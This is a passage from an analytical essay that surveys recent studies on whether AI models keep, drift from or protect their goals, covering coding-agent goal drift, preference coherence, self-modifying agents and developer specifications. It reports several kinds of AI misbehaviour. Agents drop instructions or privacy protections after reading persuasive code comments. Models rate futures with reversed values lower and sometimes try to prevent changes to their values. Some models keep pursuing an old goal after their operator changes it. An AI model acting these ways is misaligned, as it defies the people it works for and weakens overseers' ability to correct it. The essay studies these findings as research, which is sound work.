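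Training can also compete with a prompt. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule told them to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. When the rule instead required security and the comments argued for saving time, it rarely broke the rule. GPT-5 mini abandoned its goal only if that goal was the instruction itself. If its goal was a concern for security acquired in training, it kept that goal and gave up an instruction that conflicted with it.

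Some trained values were less robust. Grok Code Fast 1, another of the three models in the study, drifted away from protecting privacy when code comments argued that personal data would be useful. In every case, the change came from text the agent read, and nobody retrained the models during the experiment.

On long tasks, agents may also stop too early or count the same item twice. These failures can look like a change of goal, but the agent has not acquired a new one. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items from code repositories. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but when a task required 100, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts under each condition.

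*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which AI models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. According to the survey, software that compresses an agent's records to save space can also delete the rules the agent was supposed to follow. An agent that breaks a deleted rule has forgotten it rather than decided that it no longer matters.

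### Whether larger models have firmer preferences

The goals in these experiments mostly came from the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that models had without being given any. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, from a set of 500 that included a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. Larger models chose more consistently, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. A single numerical scale of how much a model valued each outcome also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'.

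Mazeika and colleagues tested how models rated futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Suppose a model rates a cure for a disease at 5, a kayak at 1 and a horse at 0.5. If it came to prefer the kayak to the cure, the reversal would have a size of 4. If it came to prefer the horse to the kayak, the size would be 0.5. A model that favors keeping its current values should give a lower rating to the future with the larger reversal, and this pattern was stronger in larger models.

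Goal-content integrity would predict this, but the models were only answering questions about imaginary futures. The researchers say the results do not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. They also had little trouble changing a model's values from outside. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

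The results give little support to the idea that more capable minds increasingly value power for its own sake. Models of all sizes moderately preferred outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference did not grow with size. Larger models opposed coercive power more strongly.

Larger models had more similar preferences, which fits Goertzel's claim that intelligence and goals are correlated in the actual world. However, Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data, which is closer to Heylighen's view that language models absorb human values from the text they are trained on. If they are right, the similarity is no reason to expect a superintelligence trained on something else to have the same preferences.

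A later study casts doubt on the finding that coherence grows with size. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A set about a nature reserve, for instance, might run from a badly polluted reserve to a thriving one. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose a thriving reserve over a kayak at least as often as it chooses a slightly polluted reserve over the kayak. They counted a set of seven as coherent only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

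Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the comparisons passed this test. The test is strict, since a single small dip is enough to fail it. The models' choices did mostly move in the right direction, and a curve that never fell fitted them well. But the larger models were not reliably more coherent, as the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show:

| Model | Coherent without reasoning | Coherent with reasoning |
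|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made all three models more coherent, but it made another model, GLM-4.5, less coherent. If reflection tended to unsettle preferences, we might expect reasoning to reduce coherence more often. But a model could also become more coherent by changing its preferences, and the study did not test whether the models would accept such changes. The study therefore weakens the claim that larger models have more coherent values, but it does not show whether larger models resist changes to their values more.

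### Errors that serve no goal

A paperclip maximiser would make a particular kind of mistake from its designers' point of view. It would reliably do the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether real systems fail like this or just behave erratically. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times each, and split the errors into two parts:

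error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left has high bias, and one whose arrows land all over the target has high variance. The researchers defined *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the errors are completely consistent and 1 if they are completely inconsistent.

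Error-incoherence increased as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true for science questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, in models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer, but longer attempts were more erratic even among attempts at the same question.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend for the hardest was noisy. A larger model can be less coherent and still make fewer errors, because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.03 and a variance of 0.01, and a large one has 0.005 for each. The large model's total error is a quarter of the small one's, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

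These results make it less likely that present models are secretly pursuing a fixed, unwanted goal with great consistency. They are not evidence of goal revision either, because a model could have a permanent goal of its own and still pursue it badly through a long task. The only goal in the measurements was the correct answer, which the researchers had chosen.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

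Among present systems, agents that can edit themselves most resemble the self-improving minds in the essay's argument, if any do. The original Gödel machine was a theoretical design for an AI that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. Their system began with one coding agent, which proposed a change to its own code and produced a modified copy. The system then ran the copy through a standard programming test and, if the copy could still edit code, added it to an archive of possible parents. Agents with high scores and few offspring were most likely to be chosen to produce the next copy.

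After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The search for better designs was open-ended in this sense, but the standard for judging them was fixed. The agents could not edit the test, the rules for choosing parents or the language model that powered them.

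In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further by letting agents rewrite the procedure they used to improve themselves. The agents developed better ways to store memories and track their own performance. Improvement procedures that evolved on two tasks, reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots, also helped produce agents that graded Olympiad mathematics. But the researchers kept the tests fixed, and in the main experiments also fixed the rules for selecting parent agents.

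These systems fit the essay's argument in one respect. The ability to improve other abilities was useful on several tasks, and agents with a fixed improvement procedure did worse. But it was useful as a means to a higher score, and a paperclip-maker would also use it as a means to its goal. The experiments did not compare agents that valued intelligence for its own sake with agents that had narrow goals.

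So far, self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine show that a mind can keep redesigning its methods while somebody else holds its goal fixed. They do not show whether a self-modifying system would protect an inherited goal, because the agents could not change the part that contained the goal. A better test would let agents rewrite the score that defines their goal, and check whether they kept it, made it easier to achieve or replaced it with something more general. *Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* suggests a step in this direction, a future system that would change its tasks as it developed, "as in true open-ended processes".

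### Models that reason about future versions

There is also some evidence that AI systems consider what they will become. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions, and in some cases they describe those versions as their future selves. If a model did this to protect its goals, it could preserve bad goals as easily as good ones.

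Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Equally capable models often don't do this, so capability alone doesn't seem to explain the behavior.

These findings suggest that real systems can consider how their present actions will affect their future goals, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill. But they do not show that the models value those goals for their own sake, since a model might preserve a goal only because it thinks its developers want it to. They also do not show how often models behave this way, or whether this behavior makes their goals survive training.

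### What developers select for

AI companies have little commercial reason to build a model with one permanent and peculiar goal, because the same customer may want help with both invoices and a wedding speech. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules override a business customer's instructions, which override an ordinary user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives more weight to values and judgement.

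Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* quotes OpenAI's aim for its specification to apply "0-3 months ahead of the present" and Anthropic's expectation that its constitution will "change in important ways", so neither document is meant to fix values permanently. But the article argues that the behaviour developers choose now will have a large influence on later, more powerful models. If so, developers could carry values over from one model to the next without any AI trying to protect them.

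Developers are therefore selecting mainly for obedience to changing instructions, within limits set by values that the developers themselves expect to revise. The resulting models are hard to place between Bostrom's sand-counter and Weinbaum and Veitas's fluid minds. We could say that such a model has one fixed final goal, obeying instructions, and that each task is a means to it. Moving from invoices to a wedding speech would then change only the means. Or we could say that the model takes on a new goal with every instruction. It would then revise its goals constantly, but because other people asked it to, not because it had outgrown them.

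Actual models don't quite fit either description. When Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt halfway through the investment task, from maximising profits to cutting emissions, the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. Keeping the old goal like this is a fault in an assistant, though a sand-counter that did so would be working as intended. GPT-5 mini had the opposite fault in the coding experiment, giving up an instruction that nobody with authority had withdrawn.

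Commercial competition seems to favour models that change their goals only when the right person asks. This counts against the prediction that companies will deliberately build rigid maximisers, but it also differs from the essay's prediction that winning minds will come to value intelligence. It may be a poor guide to competition after people lose control, because they would no longer be choosing which models succeed.

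None of these results could refute the possibility thesis, which needs only one possible mind for each goal, but they can supply examples. The same trading agent, with the same skills, pursued profits or lower emissions depending on its prompt, though a critic could reply that both were only means of following instructions. The retrained Llama model is a better example because its own preferences changed. It chose the outcome it valued most in 36.6 per cent of open-ended questions before retraining and 30 per cent afterwards, so it acted on its new values nearly as often as on its old ones. But it is a small model, and the thesis is controversial mainly for far more intelligent minds.
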